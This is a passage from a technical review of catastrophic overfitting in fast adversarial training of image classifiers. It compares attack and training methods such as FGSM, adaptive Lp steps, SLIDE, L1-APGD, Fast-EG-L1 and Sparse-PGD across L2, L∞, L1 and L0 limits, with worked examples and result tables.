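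The FGSM step is also longer. At ε = 8/255, it has Euclidean length ε√d = 1.74, while a common L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 128/255, or 0.50. In the example, the linear estimate rises by 9.4a for the FGSM step and by 8.7a for the L2 step, so the FGSM step is about 3.5 times as long for nearly the same predicted gain.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain that the extra distance matters because, in a second-order expansion of the loss, the error of the linear estimate grows with the square of the step's length. In the example, the error would be 12 times as large for FGSM if the loss curves equally in both directions. They used this to explain the effect of random starts, which at ε = 8/255 shorten the average change to roughly the length of a 7/255 step. When they cut the FGSM step to 7/255 without randomness, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with a random start and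 36.35% with the full step, all with early stopping.

### Collapse under an L2 limit

One-step L2 training looks safe at the common budget of ε = 128/255. When Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way for 200 epochs, its error on attacked test images rose from a low of 29.2% to 31.6% at the end. This is mild robust overfitting, similar to the rise from 28.4% to 31.1% with ten-step training.

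The clearest reports of collapse under L2 come from larger budgets. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, report that one-step L2 training on ordinary CIFAR-10 collapses around ε = 2. At ε = 1.5, where training on the ordinary images was stable, they caused a collapse by adding a faint pattern to every image, a different one for each class. The patterns make the classes easy to tell apart, but an attacker can largely cancel them when their strength is close to ε, and training collapsed at about that strength. The same range of pattern strengths caused no collapse at ε = 1.

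These L2 results are averages over three seeds, measured after training, so they don't show when robustness disappeared. The pattern experiment is still good evidence of a collapse, because a small change to the data made a stable setting fail. It also means that the largest safe ε for L2 training depends on the data. All of these collapses occurred with one attack step.

The difference between the two limits is much smaller when both are measured by Euclidean length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training was stable up to ε = 6/255, a length of 1.30. With the same type of network and the same 30-epoch schedule, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that one-step L2 training was stable at a length of 1.5 on ordinary images and failed around 2, the length of an L∞ step of about 9/255. L2 training tolerates somewhat longer steps, but its margin is much smaller than a comparison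 at the usual budgets suggests. Equal length does not mean equal difficulty, though, because an L2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels.

### Measuring gradient concentration

In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) argue that the collapse depends on the attack's direction, and that it occurs when the gradient becomes concentrated in a few input values while the attack still changes all of them. They started from a comparison on CIFAR-10, where a WideResNet-28-10 collapsed under L∞ at 8/255 but the same kind of network remained stable when trained and attacked under L2 at 32/255. That L2 budget is a quarter of the common one, and the L∞ step is almost 14 times as long as the L2 step. The comparison shows that L2 training is stable at small budgets, but it can't separate the effect of the norm from that of the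 step length.

Their first measure of concentration comes from physics, where the participation ratio describes how many sites an electron's state is spread over. They adapt it to gradients as

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

The participation ratio PR₁ is 1 when only one gradient entry is nonzero and d when all entries have the same size. In the example above it is about 300. The cosine between the L2 and L∞ steps is √(PR₁/d), so a low participation ratio means a wide angle between the steps. PR₁ dropped sharply when their L∞ run collapsed. That timing fits their explanation, but the collapse could equally have caused the concentration.

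Their second measure, the entropy gap, treats the absolute gradient entries as shares of a total, ρⱼ = |gⱼ|/‖g‖₁:

- H = −Σⱼ ρⱼ log ρⱼ
- Hₘ = −(1/d) Σⱼ log ρⱼ
- ΔH = Hₘ − H

H is the Shannon entropy. Hₘ gives every entry equal weight, so tiny entries make it large. The gap between them is zero when all entries are equal and grows as the shares become more uneven. Mehouachi and Jabari found that the gap fell at the collapse, although one would expect it to widen as gradients concentrate. The largest entries may have grown while the smallest moved closer to the rest. Either way, the two measures don't describe a single kind of concentration.

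### A step that adapts to the gradient

Between L2 and L∞ lies a family of Lp limits, with p from 2 upwards. The best one-step change under such a limit is

δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The Lp step is the L2 step at p = 2 and approaches FGSM as p grows. If one gradient entry is 1% as large as another, the step changes the corresponding input value 1% as much at p = 2, 22% as much at p = 4 and 86% as much at p = 32. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that lowering p never widens the angle between the step and the gradient.

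A fixed p did not solve the problem. With ε = 8/255, p = 2 or 4 kept training stable but gave only 20% to 40% accuracy under 50-step PGD. CIFAR-10 training stayed stable up to about p = 16 to 32, and CIFAR-100 training collapsed from p = 16 upwards. Step length could account for much of the CIFAR-10 result. An Lp step is at most ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p) long, which is 1.05 at p = 16 and 1.35 at p = 32, close to the longest stable plain FGSM step. But the Lp and FGSM experiments used different networks and optimisers, and real gradients give shorter steps than this maximum.

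Their training method therefore chooses p separately for each image:

1. Compute the gradient at the unaltered image and add a tiny constant to its absolute values for numerical stability.
2. Compute PR₁ and ΔH, and from them q = 1 + (τ√(d/PR₁) − 1)/ΔH. This comes from a first-order approximation of the cosine, with τ as its target value.
3. Take the Lp step with the resulting p, and train on the changed image.

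The target is τ = cos((1 − β)θ), where θ is the angle between the L2 and L∞ steps. β = 0 keeps the L∞ step, and β = 1 aims for the L2 direction. The recommended values of β are between 0.01 and 0.1, so the method stays much closer to FGSM than to an L2 step.

Continuing the example, suppose the small gradient entries are a thousandth the size of the large ones. The entropy gap is then about 6.2, and β = 0.04 gives p of about 42. The step changes the 300 important values by 0.87ε and the others by 0.74ε. The rule shortens the step by a quarter but raises its cosine with the gradient only from 0.32 to 0.37. At ε = 8/255 the step is as long as an FGSM step of 6/255, which is short enough for plain FGSM training to remain stable.

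### What the adaptive step achieved

A later revision of the paper tests the method on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark, with a ResNet-18, ε = 8/255 and three seeds. The adaptive step alone reached 46.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.28% for plain FGSM, and took only 2% longer to train. The revision's best result, 49.62%, needed two additions that raised the training time to 1.42 times that of FGSM. One was a penalty on differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and at the attacked point. The other was a random start, which adds noise even though the paper's subtitle describes the solution as noiseless.

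| Training method on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive p | 46.77% | none in three seeds |
| Adaptive p, random start and penalty | 49.62% | none in three seeds |
| FGSM, random start and penalty | 45.96% | one of three seeds |

In the control, which used an FGSM step with the same additions, one seed's accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The best checkpoint from that run, saved before the fall, reached only 39.21% under AutoAttack. The other two seeds averaged 49.34% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the adaptive method. The adaptive step's main advantage over FGSM here was stability, although its clean accuracy was also about three points higher than in the two stable control runs. One collapse in three runs is a small sample for estimating how much more stable it is.

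On CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04, the adaptive step without the additions collapsed late in training, after the checkpoint used for the reported accuracy. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for that dataset. In separate 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a different network and optimiser, they saw no collapse at 8/255 or 16/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, FGSM fine-tuning ended with 0.08% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while the adaptive step reached 19.79%.

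AutoAttack measures the robustness of these networks more reliably than PGD, especially at large ε. In the WideResNet experiments on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the adaptive method scored 37.16% under 50-step PGD but 25.89% under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, the one-step method with stronger noise, scored 25.11% and 22.50%. The adaptive method's lead was therefore about 12 points under PGD but about 3 under AutoAttack.

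All of these results concern robustness to L∞ attacks. The adaptive method uses some of the geometry of an L2 step, but an L2 step with ε = 8/255 is only 0.03 long, one sixteenth of the common L2 budget. Training with this method therefore gives no evidence about whether networks collapse when trained to resist L2 attacks of ordinary or large size. The L2 runs by Rice and colleagues and by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues do test this.

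The success of the adaptive step also doesn't establish that concentration causes the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues blame large, fixed steps that vary too little in size or direction, and their own method draws a random step size for each input value. An adaptive Lp step also varies between input values and between images, so their account could explain its stability too. Mehouachi and Jabari did not test an FGSM step shortened for each image to the length of their adaptive step. If training with that step also remained stable, a shorter step would be enough to explain their result.

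## Why can L1 training collapse even with ten attack steps?

Ten small attack steps kept L∞ training on CIFAR-10 stable at the usual budget, but ten steps are not always enough under an L1 limit. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against a standard ten-step L1 attack at the usual budget, and partway through training it lost nearly all its robustness to a stronger L1 attack. The likely cause is that the training attack changed only a small, fixed number of input values at each step, so training covered a narrow part of the allowed perturbations. It is less clear which feature of such attacks causes the collapse, because the remedies that work change several features at once.

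### The best step under an L1 limit

An L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes at ε. Changing value j by one unit in the direction of its gradient gⱼ adds |gⱼ| to the linear estimate of the rise in loss, so the best single step puts the whole change on the value with the largest |gⱼ|. With the gradient (4, 3, 2, 1) and ε = 1, the best single step is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the estimated rise is 4.

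The usual L1 budget on CIFAR-10, ε = 12, allows very different kinds of change. Spread evenly over all 3,072 input values, it changes each by about 1/255, for a total L2 length of 0.22. The same budget also lets an attacker change twelve values from 0 to 1, which gives an L2 length of 3.46. That is well above the length of 2 at which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw one-step L2 training collapse.

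An attack that alters one value per step gets almost nowhere in ten steps. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore proposed Sparse L1 Descent, or SLIDE, which divides each step equally among the k values with the largest gradients:

δ ← Π(δ + α · e/k), where eⱼ = sign(gⱼ) for the k largest |gⱼ| and 0 for the rest

Here α is the L1 size of the step, and Π brings δ back within the L1 limit. In the example, the top-two step is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), with an estimated rise of 3.5. This step loses a little of the estimated rise but changes two values at once.

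Croce and Hein used the default setting for CIFAR-10, k = 1% of the values, or 31 of 3,072. With their step size of 3.06, each chosen value moves by about 0.1, or 25/255. About four steps can use up the budget of 12.

### The pixel range changes the problem

Input values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker can raise a value of 0.9 by only 0.1. The allowed set is therefore the part of the L1 ball that lies inside this range. This restriction also affects L∞ and L2 attacks, but Croce and Hein point out that it matters most under L1, where the budget is much larger.

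The restriction makes the steepest step less sparse. The step now pushes the value with the largest gradient to the edge of its range, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. If the first value in the example has room to move by 0.4 and the others by 0.5, the steepest step becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0), and its estimated rise is 3.3. For random images and gradients of roughly CIFAR-10 size, Croce and Hein calculated that the steepest step at ε = 12 changes 24.7 values on average, so SLIDE's 31 is reasonable, although SLIDE moves each value only part of the way.

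The pixel range also affects the projection back to the allowed set. SLIDE projects the change onto the L1 ball and then clips the image to the pixel range, which can shrink the change more than necessary. Suppose two pixel values can increase by at most 0.1 and 0.5, the budget is 1, and the proposed change is (1.0, 0.4). The L1 projection subtracts 0.2 from each, giving (0.8, 0.2), and clipping reduces this to (0.1, 0.2), with a total of 0.3. An exact projection onto the combined set gives (0.1, 0.4), with a total of 0.5.

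Croce and Hein proved that the two-stage method never uses more of the budget than the exact projection and often uses less. In simulations with steps that changed fewer than 50 values, the two-stage method usually ended far inside the allowed set, while the exact projection stayed on the L1 boundary. SLIDE's steps also change fewer than 50 values, so it has trouble reaching parts of the allowed set. The exact projection takes about the same time to compute as the two-stage method.

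### How L1-APGD adapts

Croce and Hein built these points into L1-APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts itself as it runs. It uses the same kind of step as SLIDE, but with the exact projection and with no fixed number of values:

1. The attack starts with dense updates, which change 20% of the values in the standard version, and a step size equal to ε.
2. At regular intervals, it counts how many values differ from the original image in the best change found so far. It divides this count by 1.5 to get the number of values for the next updates.
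3. If that number has fallen by less than 5% since the last check, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best change found so far.

The early steps explore many values, and later ones refine a smaller group. For long evaluations, Croce and Hein use a version that spends its first iterations in L1 balls of radius 3ε and then 2ε before shrinking the perturbation to ε. Their L1 version of AutoAttack combines this attack with two others, one of which uses no gradients.

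Training uses a shorter form. L1-APGD takes ten steps, starts with 5% of the values, or about 154, and readjusts after every step. The two training attacks differ in three ways:

| | SLIDE | L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed per step | 31 | about 154 at first, then adapted to each image |
| Step size at ε = 12 | 3.06 | 12 at first, later between 1.2 and 12 |
| Return to the allowed set | L1 ball, then pixel range | exact |

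### The ten-step collapse

Croce and Hein trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 12 with each attack and tracked their accuracy over 30 epochs. The SLIDE-trained network was at first robust to both ten-step SLIDE and 100-step L1-APGD. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under L1-APGD fell to nearly 0%, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. The same drop appeared on training and test images, so this was not robust overfitting.

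This case meets the full standard for catastrophic overfitting. L1-APGD found the adversarial inputs directly, so confirming the failure doesn't require a gradient-free attack.

Ten-step L1-APGD training did not collapse. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 variant this way for 100 epochs, and their final network reached 87.1% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy was 65.9% under SLIDE with ten restarts of 100 steps and 60.3% under the L1 version of AutoAttack. The worst case over five other attacks was 59.7%, 0.6 points below the AutoAttack figure. That gap is far too small to be a collapse, but Croce and Hein suspect that the network had overfitted slightly to L1-APGD, an adaptive attack that generated its training examples and is also part of AutoAttack.

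Croce and Hein cite an earlier case, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), whose L1 training with PGD produced a network with less than 8% robust accuracy at ε = 12. Such low accuracy is consistent with collapse but doesn't prove it. Tramèr and Boneh had noticed overfitting when they trained with a fixed sparsity, so they chose the share of changed values at random, between 0.5% and 20%. They used 20 steps because ten were too weak.

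Tramèr and Boneh also found gradient masking on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a network against L∞, L1 and L2 gradient attacks together, and it appeared robust to the L1 and L2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. A network can therefore still have masked gradients after training against strong gradient attacks. The experiment does not isolate an L1 collapse, though, because it combined all three attack types.

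### Why extra steps do not correct the sparsity

Ten SLIDE steps from an unaltered image can change at most 310 of its 3,072 values, because each step changes at most 31. The real number is probably smaller, since the largest gradients often stay at the same values and the L1 projection resets small changes to zero. Ten-step SLIDE therefore cannot produce a faint change to the whole image, even though the L1 limit allows one. Recomputing the gradient helps the attack choose better values, but it doesn't change how many values each step selects.

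The strength of an attack on a trained network depends heavily on this number. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE for 100 steps on CIFAR-10 networks, varying the share of values it changed. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 12 for three of these networks, with L1-APGD for comparison. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| How the network was trained | SLIDE, 0.1% | SLIDE, 1% | SLIDE, 3% | SLIDE, 10% | L1-APGD |
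|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step L1-APGD | 74.5% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 61.3% |
| L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together | 71.7% | 53.8% | 51.8% | 64.7% | 50.4% |
| L∞ attacks only | 34.0% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 59.4% | 8.0% |

For the L∞-trained network, SLIDE with 10% of the values overestimates robustness by 45 points compared with SLIDE at 1%, although both attacks take 100 steps. The best share also differs between networks. A network's weights change throughout training, so a share that works well early on may work poorly later. If the network becomes harder to attack at the chosen share, SLIDE cannot switch to another.

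Croce and Hein hypothesized something similar. They suggested that standard L1 attacks produce changes whose sparsity varies little, so training never explores the whole threat model. But when they raised SLIDE's share from 1% to 5%, training no longer collapsed. The share was still fixed, so lack of variation cannot be the only cause. The network's final robust accuracy was only about 50%, roughly ten points below that of the L1-APGD network.

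The 5% result suggests that excessive sparsity causes the collapse, but other explanations are possible. If the L1 size of the step stays at 3.06, spreading it over 154 values instead of 31 reduces its Euclidean length from 0.55 to 0.25, which could itself help. A denser step is also less affected by the two-stage projection. The comparison therefore shows that changing the sparsity was enough to prevent collapse in this experiment, but not why.

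### Fast-EG-L1: a Euclidean step inside an L1 limit

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, attribute the collapse to how existing attacks choose which input values to change. Steps like SLIDE's are a form of coordinate descent, which changes only a few input values at a time. Jiang and colleagues argue that this strongly favours sparse changes, and that the network overfits to them and becomes vulnerable to denser ones. In their analysis, adversarial training is more likely to collapse under L1 than under L2 or L∞ because existing L1 methods use coordinate descent.

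Their alternative, Fast-EG-L1, takes one step along the whole gradient, as an L2 attack would, and then returns the result to an L1 ball:

δ ← Π(δ + √ε · g/‖g‖₂), where Π projects onto the L1 ball of radius 2ε

The step has Euclidean length √ε, the greatest length possible for a change whose L1 size is ε and in which no value moves by more than 1. The training budget is twice the test budget.

With the gradient (4, 3, 2, 1) and ε = 1, the gradient has length √30, or 5.48, so the Euclidean step is about (0.73, 0.55, 0.37, 0.18). Its L1 size is 1.83, which is below the training budget of 2, so the projection leaves it alone. If the training budget were 1, the projection would subtract 0.21 from each value and set the last to zero:

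| Step from (4, 3, 2, 1) | Change | L1 size |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest L1 step | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Top-two step, as in SLIDE | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Euclidean step, training budget 1 | (0.52, 0.33, 0.15, 0) | 1 |
| Fast-EG-L1, training budget 2 | (0.73, 0.55, 0.37, 0.18) | 1.83 |

The projection matters more for real images. At ε = 12 the Euclidean step has length 3.46, and its L1 size exceeds the training budget of 24 whenever the gradient's participation ratio, the measure of concentration that Mehouachi and Jabari used, is above 48. If the gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image followed a bell curve, about 770 values would remain nonzero after the projection, 25 times as many as SLIDE changes in one step. More concentrated gradients would leave fewer. The number of changed values therefore adapts to each image, although Fast-EG-L1 has no explicit rule for sparsity.

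### Results and cost

Jiang and colleagues compared Fast-EG-L1 with the multi-step method AutoPGD and several methods that need less computation. The table lists each method's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its training time on CIFAR-10. NuAT is a one-step method with an added penalty, and FGSM-RS is random-start FGSM adapted to L1.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 | Hours, CIFAR-10 |
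|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 55.77% | 42.18% | not listed | 2.58 |
| Fast-EG-L1 | 50.27% | 38.03% | 46.74% | 0.67 |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 36.46% | 45.82% | 1.01 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 35.79% | 30.28% | 0.65 |
| GradAlign | 36.38% | 33.19% | not listed | 1.52 |
| FGSM-RS | 36.29% | 33.23% | 36.64% | 0.76 |

Fast-EG-L1 was the most robust of the fast methods on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it took about a quarter of AutoPGD's training time, but its robust accuracy was 5.5 points lower. On ImageNet-100, it trained in about 22 hours, while NuAT took 29 hours and came within a point of its robust accuracy. Fast-EG-L1 is therefore a good compromise when training time is limited, but it does not replace a multi-step attack.

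These final accuracies do not show whether any run collapsed. FGSM-RS has 36% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which looks like a weak defence. Croce and Hein's curves are therefore better evidence that coordinate-descent training can collapse under L1.

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows how much Fast-EG-L1 depends on its enlarged training budget. They kept the test budget at ε = 12 and varied the radius of the training ball:

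| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 69.70% | 38.15% |
| 1.5ε | 78.35% | 48.85% |
| 2ε | 76.14% | 50.27% |
| 2.5ε | 72.77% | 49.63% |
| 3ε | 70.05% | 48.10% |

With a training budget of ε, the Euclidean step was less than two points better than FGSM-RS. Most of the improvement came from training on larger perturbations. Clean accuracy was also lower at ε than at 2ε, although a smaller training budget usually raises it. An unstable run at ε could explain both the small gain and the low clean accuracy.

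The larger budget also makes the changes denser, so the gain does not refute the sparsity account. In the four-value example, the step changes three values with a training budget of 1 and all four with a budget of 2. In the bell-curve calculation, doubling the budget raises the number of surviving values from about 430 to 770. The larger budget also strengthens the attack, and either effect could explain the gain. Training against coordinate descent with the same doubled budget would help separate the two effects. If that also prevented collapse, the Euclidean direction would matter less than Jiang and colleagues suggest.

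### What sparsity adds to local linearity

A multi-step attack can fail when its steps are sparse, even though Andriushchenko and Flammarion's local-linearity account suggests that more steps will help, since each new gradient corrects the linear estimate. If each step uses only the 31 largest entries of the gradient, the network can become highly nonlinear along directions that change many values at once, and training will rarely correct it there.

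The two accounts are compatible, because overfitting to sparse changes may be what makes the loss nonlinear, but they imply different remedies. GradAlign prevented collapse under L∞ even at budgets too large for plain FGSM training. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison under L1, however, it was no more robust than FGSM-RS and took twice as long on CIFAR-10. This is evidence against a lack of alignment being the main obstacle in L1 training, although the penalty strength could also have been unsuitable for L1.

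Two gradients can be closely aligned and still give very different L1 steps. The gradients (4, 3, 2, 1) and (4, 4.1, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, so GradAlign would hardly distinguish them. Yet the steepest L1 step changes only the first coordinate for the first gradient and only the second coordinate for the second, so the two steps are at right angles. This is harmless while the loss is nearly linear, because a step on the first coordinate still raises the loss almost as much as the best step. Once the loss curves, a small change in the gradient can send the attack to a different part of the allowed set. L2 steps change gradually with the gradient, so they do not have this problem.

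Step length alone cannot explain why SLIDE training collapsed. It is the main rival explanation because sparse changes have a greater Euclidean length than dense ones of the same L1 size. But L1-APGD's first training step has a Euclidean length of about 0.97 before projection, compared with 0.55 for a SLIDE step, and L1-APGD training remained stable. The two attacks also differ in projection and later step sizes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of step length.

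In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's L∞ experiment, corner changes were harmless when a strong attack chose the corner, which suggests a better test for L1. It would use a strong attack to find the worst change to at most 31 values and train only on such changes. If training remained stable, the sparsity of the examples would be harmless, and the fault would lie in SLIDE's choice of values. A collapse would strongly support Jiang and colleagues. One reason to doubt that sparse examples are harmful in themselves is that Croce and Hein expect the most damaging changes to lie on parts of the L1 boundary where few values change. In long runs, the late updates of L1-APGD also become about as sparse as theory predicts, at around 2ε values.

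Recent work on attacks makes the vulnerability to dense changes more plausible. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept the L1 budget fixed and capped how far any single value could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' original success. The median size of the largest change fell by 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. Against one CIFAR-100 network, L1-APGD succeeded on 98.26% of images with a cap of 2/255 and on 97.38% without one. At the paper's CIFAR budget of 4, using the whole budget under this cap requires changing at least 510 values.

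Dense L1 weaknesses are therefore common before adversarial training begins, and SLIDE with 31 values per step is a poor way to remove them. SLIDE also needed a looser cap than L1-APGD on all six networks to keep 95% of its original success. Shirian and colleagues found much more variation among adversarially trained networks, so these results don't show that every L1-trained network has the same weakness. They studied attacks on finished networks rather than collapse during training, and their CIFAR budget was a third of the one Croce and Hein used.

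The choice of values matters even more under an L0 limit, where the attacker may change only a limited number of pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) attributes the collapse in this setting to one-step attacks that change the wrong locations.

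## What goes wrong in single-step training against L0 attacks?

Single-step training against L0 attacks produces networks that resist the training attack but fail completely against stronger ones. Zhong and colleagues attribute this failure to the training attack changing the wrong pixels. Their experiments only partly support this explanation, because they also prevented the failure by changing the training loss while still using a single-step attack.

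### Which pixels to change, and by how much

An L0 budget limits how many pixels an attacker may change, but not by how much. The usual test budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 20, which lets the attacker change any 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels to any colour. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, and compare such attacks to broken pixels or dirt on a windshield.

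An L0 attacker has to choose which pixels to change as well as their new colours. If the limit is 20 pixels out of 1,024, there are more than 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose them, and an attack cannot move gradually from one choice to another. The average of two allowed changes that alter separate sets of 20 pixels alters all 40 by half as much, which breaks the limit. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Unlike the allowed sets under L∞, L2 and L1, the L0 set is not convex.

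The linear estimate of the loss still gives a best single step. For each pixel, the attacker moves the three colour values as far as their range allows in the direction of the gradient and adds up the estimated gains, then keeps the 20 pixels with the largest totals. This step can have an L2 length of up to √60, about 7.7, because it may change 60 colour values by as much as 1 each, whereas an FGSM step at 8/255 has a length of 1.74. Over such a distance, the gradient at the unaltered image is a poor predictor of which pixels matter most.

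Repeating the gradient step does not solve the problem by itself. Croce and Hein adapted PGD to the L0 limit by taking a step on all pixels, keeping the ε pixels with the largest changes and resetting the rest. Suppose ε = 1 and the attack has already raised pixel A by 0.6. If the next step raises pixel B by 0.3, the attack keeps the change to A and returns B to its original value. B's change then has to build up from zero again, even if changing B fully would do far more damage than changing A.

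Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against the PGD₀ attack. Its accuracy was 56.0% under PGD₀ and 2.4% under a much stronger combination of attacks. This gap suggests a collapse in multi-step training, but final accuracies alone cannot confirm it.

### How Sparse-PGD searches

Zhong and Liu's own attack, Sparse-PGD, separates the two choices by writing the change as a product:

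δ = p ⊙ m

Here p holds a possible colour change for every pixel, m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel that the attack changes and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. A mask of zeros and ones cannot change gradually, so the attack keeps a score s for every pixel and builds the mask from the scores. Each run proceeds as follows:

1. Start with random colour changes p and random scores s.
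2. Set m to 1 for the ε pixels with the highest scores, and compute the gradient g of the loss at x + p ⊙ m.
3. Move each colour change by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign of its gradient, and keep every colour within its range.
4. Update the scores by s ← s + β · h/‖h‖₂, where h = g · p · σ′(s), summed over the three colours, and β is the step size. σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1.
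5. Rebuild the mask from the new scores, and return to step 2 unless the network already misclassifies the image.

A one-step attack can choose pixels badly because, under the formula for h, a pixel's score rises only if its current colour change raises the loss. Suppose three grey pixels have gradients 1, 3 and 1, random colour changes of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, and scores of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1. The values of h are about 0.10, −0.29 and 0.05. The second pixel is the most sensitive, but its score falls because its random starting change points the wrong way. An attack with more steps can correct the colour change and then raise the score, but a one-step attack has to choose its pixels before that correction can affect the scores.

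The attack can also get stuck because small changes in the scores usually don't alter the mask. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row and the attack has not succeeded, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores. During training, when few steps are available, Zhong and Liu wait until the mask has stayed the same for ten steps instead.

They also use two versions of the gradient for p. One updates only the pixels in the current mask, which refines the present choice. The other updates every pixel, so that pixels outside the mask already have useful colours if they enter it later. They pick one at random for each training batch.

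For testing, Zhong and Liu combine both versions with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. This ensemble, Sparse-AutoAttack, runs each attack for up to 10,000 iterations, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail.

Zhong and Liu trained a CIFAR-10 network against 20-step Sparse-PGD. It kept at least 75% accuracy against both gradient versions of the attack, even with 10,000 iterations, but the gradient-free Sparse-RS attack reduced its accuracy to 36.2%. The network therefore had masked gradients even though it was trained with a multi-step attack.

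### One step against twenty

Zhong and Liu trained networks with plain adversarial training (sAT), which fits the network to the attacked images, and with sTRADES, which uses the TRADES loss instead. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 120 pixels, six times the test budget.

Zhong and colleagues repeated both with the attack cut to a single step. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under Sparse-AutoAttack at ε = 20:

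| Training loss | 1 step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (sAT) | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 61.7% |

Plain one-step training failed at training budgets of 20, 40 and 120 pixels, and a random start did not help. It also failed on other architectures, leaving ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with 0.8% robust accuracy and Swin Transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, with 0.1%. Zhong and colleagues class these runs as catastrophic overfitting, but not one-step sTRADES, whose 31.0% looks more like the result of a weak defence.

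### The interpolation test

Zhong and colleagues tested whether a collapsed L0 network fails on smaller versions of the one-step change, as some collapsed L∞ networks do. They generated one-step changes δ at ε = 20, then measured accuracy on x + tδ for values of t between 0 and 1. Lowering t shrinks the changes but keeps them on the same 20 pixels.

| Training budget | t = 0 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.6 | t = 1 | Sparse-AutoAttack |
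|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 77.5% | 69.8% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 pixels | 70.2% | 63.1% | 64.3% | 79.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 pixels | 32.5% | 26.5% | 24.5% | 41.5% | 65.2% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

The network trained with 20 pixels kept at least 69% accuracy at every tested point. Its accuracy dips by only about eight points near t = 0.2, while Sparse-AutoAttack fools it on every image. Shrinking the one-step change therefore cannot explain the failure. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack selects poor locations and that its magnitudes are not the main problem.

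The full attack also raises accuracy, from 77.5% on clean images to 90.4% on attacked ones, and accuracy rises on the training images too. A plausible reason is that the changes carry information about the correct label, as He and colleagues found for FGSM changes after an L∞ collapse. Zhong and colleagues did not run the random-label test that would check this.

However, the interpolation test is narrower than their conclusion. It scales all 20 colour changes by the same factor, so it never tries changing a pixel's colour in another direction or scaling some changes more than others. A stricter test would fix the 20 pixels chosen by the one-step attack and search over their colours with many steps. If the network still classified most images correctly, the locations would clearly be at fault. The row for 120 pixels adds little evidence, because that network already misclassifies two thirds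 of the clean images.

Zhong and colleagues also compared the locations directly, by measuring how many pixels differ between one-step changes and those found by Sparse-AutoAttack, divided by the budget. The ratio was close to 2, the value for two changes with no pixel in common. This fits their account, but the networks they used were trained with 20 steps and had not collapsed. The one-step locations may also be different without being worse, since an image may have many damaging sets of 20 pixels. Comparing how much the loss rises at each set would test more directly whether they are worse.

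A larger training budget is meant to improve the locations of the changed pixels. Zhong and colleagues found that as the budget grows, the pixels changed in training overlap more with the 20 that Sparse-AutoAttack changes. Part of this increase is automatic, because a random set of 20 pixels covers about 2% of any other 20 on average, while a random set of 120 covers about 12%. But the extra pixels didn't prevent the collapse in plain one-step training, and they made training less stable and lowered clean accuracy.

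### The argument from a rough loss

Zhong and colleagues add a second explanation, which concerns how the loss responds to changes in the weights. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two nearby settings of the weights, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst allowed changes to one image under each. They prove that the gradients of the adversarial loss at these settings differ by at most

a‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + b‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4c

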